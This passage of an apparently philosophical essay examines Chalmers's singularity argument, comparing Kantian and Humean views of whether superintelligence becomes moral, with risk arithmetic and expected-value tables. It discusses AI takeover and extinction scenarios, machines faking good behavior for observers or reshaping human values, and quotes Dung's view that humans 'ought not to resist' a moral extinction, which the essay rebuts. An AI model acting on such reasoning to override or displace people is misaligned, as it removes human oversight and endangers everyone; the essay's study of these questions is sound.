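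The table works better for some values than for others. If Kant is right, honesty fits what reason requires, but obedience doesn't always. A machine that always obeys will do wrong when people tell it to, and if it also values fulfilling human values, whatever they are, it will continue our moral mistakes. If someone had built such a machine in 1750, it might have helped run the slave trade. So instilling obedience could delay the moral improvement that a Kantian hopes for. Obedience may still be worth instilling in early systems, because people can't yet tell whether a machine is disobeying for good reasons or bad ones.

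If Kant is right, going slowly could also increase the risk by prolonging the dangerous period. Suppose that machines become reliably moral at the 20th generation, and that until then there is a 1% chance of disaster each year. At one generation a month, the dangerous period lasts 20 months and the total risk is about 1.7%. At one generation a year, it lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 18%. Going slowly would be safer only if the extra time for study cut the yearly risk to less than about a twelfth of 1%. If Hume is right, machines don't become safe by themselves at any generation, so hurrying has no such benefit.

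This isn't a good reason to hurry, though, because nobody knows where that point would be or whether it exists. A developer who raced towards it and was wrong would have a superintelligence with unexamined values. Careful study could also provide evidence about who is right. If people raised several confined systems with different starting values, and the systems treated one another better as they became more intelligent, that would be some support for Kant. Chalmers's rule about letting in little information would help, because a system that knew nothing about its observers would find it harder to fake good behavior for them.

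### Whether a moral machine would be benign

The second row of the table relies on the assumption that a moral AI++ would be good for humans, but Chalmers gives a reason to doubt this earlier in his article. He says that if non-human systems entirely replaced humans, it would plausibly be bad for us, but there is a case that it would be objectively good, at least if the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. An AI++ would be to us roughly as we are to mice, and most people would clear mice out of a house so that a family could live there.

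Chalmers recommends the Asimovian values "from a prudential point of view", meaning that they are good for us, though morality might require something else. He makes a similar point about human-based AI, which would be in our interest but might not be the morally better choice if the alternative were to create an objectively better species.

Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was for the best. They say that if that conclusion were true, we should probably not call extinction a risk. They see some support for the conclusion from an evolutionary point of view, and add that extinction might come about without harming anyone, for example if people freely stopped having children. They don't spell the argument out, and say they don't wish to advocate the position. Dung writes in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human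 extinction if extinction were morally good, but that in this case "we probably ought not to resist it".

Dung's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Suppose surgeons could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Even if five survivors are better than one, most people think the visitor is allowed to run away. They also think the surgeons would be wrong to chase him, since he has a right not to be killed. If morality includes rights like this, people would be entitled to resist their extinction, and a supermoral machine wouldn't try to kill them. Whatever we make of Müller and Cannon's point about the word "risk", someone deciding whether to help build an AI++ might reasonably want to know whether her children will survive it.

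So whether a moral machine would be benign depends on what morality requires. The danger of replacement is greatest if morality only requires maximizing the value in the world. Kant rejected that view, since he forbade treating people merely as means. If he is right about both the source and the content of morality, a fully moral AI++ wouldn't kill people to make room for something better. This makes the step from "supermoral" to "benign" stronger in Chalmers's scenario than it would be on some other theories, but it depends on Kant being right about both.

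Even a machine that respected everyone's rights might not leave humans enough to live on. Kant held that rational beings are owed respect, and there could be far more rational machines than humans. Humans currently use energy at roughly 2,400 watts each. If eight billion people had to share that supply equally with eight trillion machines, each person and machine would get about 2.4 watts, but a human body needs about 100 watts to stay alive. A fair machine could avoid this by producing more energy or creating fewer machines, but equal treatment alone doesn't guarantee that it would.

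Many people would want more than survival anyway. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold say that, for safety, we want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, but they ask whether AI would eventually have to police our values. A machine that held people to a much higher standard than they usually meet might protect their lives but leave them much less free.

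Chalmers thinks humans in a world with AI++ could become extinct, live in isolation, live as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He much prefers the last option, even to a world in which the AI++ systems cared about our happiness above everything else, because he wants us to be their peers. On the Kantian view, however, people who enhanced themselves enough might also find some of their present values irrational and give them up, possibly including the attachments that made them want to survive.

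### When trying for friendliness makes things worse

The Oxford University Press essay rejects the reasoning in the table, which is that one might ignore Kant's view because superintelligences with the correct values would surely be friendly, so only Hume's view is worrying. The essay calls this optimism "illicitly anthropocentric" because people might expect other humans to arrive at values that are good for humans, but they have no right to expect this of a superintelligence.

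The argument is that a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted, pleasant and distressing experiences, and relationships that can go well or badly. So it would have to be a rational agent and not just an efficient machine. But if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge, and those shared values may not include concern for us.

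The essay suggests that every rational agent wants knowledge, whatever its goals, because knowledge helps it pursue them. In trying to understand the universe better than we do, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose. This might change what they want, and more completely than it would change people, because they can reprogramme themselves. If humans had no part in that purpose, machines designed to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside. We could then be worse off than if nobody had tried to make them friendly.

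The essay may well be by the philosopher Tim Mulgan. According to his University of St Andrews profile, *Prof Tim Mulgan*, he studies the view that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant, and argues that the metaphysical case for it is at least as strong as the case for either theism or atheism. Someone who agreed would take the objection more seriously than most people do. But according to the same profile, this view supports a liberal, impartial morality. If so, a machine that learned that humans were irrelevant to the universe's purpose might still have to treat us decently, just as a person who learned this would still have to treat her neighbours decently.

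This objection isn't really about Kant, who would call it heteronomy for a will to take its principle from a newly discovered cosmic purpose. If he is right, a fully rational agent must never treat people merely as means, even to serve the universe. The essay describes a third possibility, in which reason changes what a machine wants but leads it to values that are neither Kant's nor ours. Chalmers leaves room for this when he says that intelligence might affect values without correlating with morality. His joke about dualist machines also fits the essay's warning against assuming that a superintelligence's values would be familiar.

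The first step of the argument is open to question. An anaesthetist who had never felt pain could still do her job well by relying on what patients told her and how their bodies reacted. A superintelligence might likewise help people without knowing what their lives felt like. But a powerful machine that judged its success by what people said could change what they said, which the anaesthetist can't do. This is close to Chalmers's worry about a machine that alters our values to fulfil them. So for a system with that much power, reliable friendliness may take more than observation, as the essay claims.

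The comparison at the end is harder to accept. Trying to build a friendly machine makes people worse off only if the machine they would otherwise have got would have been better for them. Chalmers thinks that machine would also be very dangerous, even if it were merely neutral about us. And if it were a rational agent, it would have made the same discovery and adopted the same purpose. So trying for friendliness does harm only when it makes a rational agent of a system that would not otherwise have been one.

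Trying to make a machine friendly could backfire. A machine built only to win chess games or trade shares might stay so narrow that people could contain it, whereas a friendly one would need to understand nearly everything about human life. People would also trust the friendly machine more, so they might put it in charge of power stations and armies, give up their means of resisting it, and have no defence when its values changed. This false confidence is probably the best reason to think the attempt could backfire, although the essay doesn't mention it.

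Friendliness might also do some good before it failed. If the machine took fifty years to discover its higher purpose, people would have fifty good years that they might not have had otherwise.

### How likely the third case would have to be

An example with invented numbers can show what would have to be true for the objection to succeed. Suppose outcomes for humans range from 0, the worst, to 100, the best.

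| | Values instilled | Not instilled | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hume is right | 60 | 5 | +55 |
| Kant is right | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Reason leads to non-human values | 5 | 20 | −15 |

Let *h* be the probability that Hume is right and *n* the probability that reason leads to non-human values. The expected gain from instilling values is

$$55h-15n.$$

The expected gain from following Chalmers's advice is negative only if the probability of the third case (*n*) is more than 55/15, or about 3.7, times the probability that Hume is right (*h*). Someone who gave Hume 60%, Kant 15% and the third case 25% would expect to gain about 29 points by following the advice. If she kept Kant at 15%, she would expect the advice to do more harm than good only if she put the third case above about 67%, and Hume below about 18%. Few people who share Chalmers's sympathy for Hume would choose those probabilities.

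These figures assume that if Hume is right and designers try to instil good values, they succeed. Let *q* be the chance that they do. Let *r* be the chance that, in the third case, the machine would have been a rational agent even if nobody had tried to make it friendly. The advice then backfires only if

$$\frac{n}{h}>\frac{55q}{15(1-r)}.$$

If designers have only a one in five chance of success and *r* is 0, the threshold falls from 3.7 to about 0.7, so the advice could fail even if the third case were somewhat less likely than Hume's view. With the same chance of success and *r* at one half, the threshold is about 1.5. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is to instil values, as well as on who is right about reason. The more likely designers are to fail, the more reason they have to worry about what their attempt might create.

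That still wouldn't be a good reason to build a superintelligence and leave its values to chance. With these numbers, doing so scores 5 if Hume is right and 20 in the third case, both terrible. If the danger comes from turning machines into rational agents, it would make more sense to build only systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Chalmers considers this option, but expects that someone would eventually build agents anyway.
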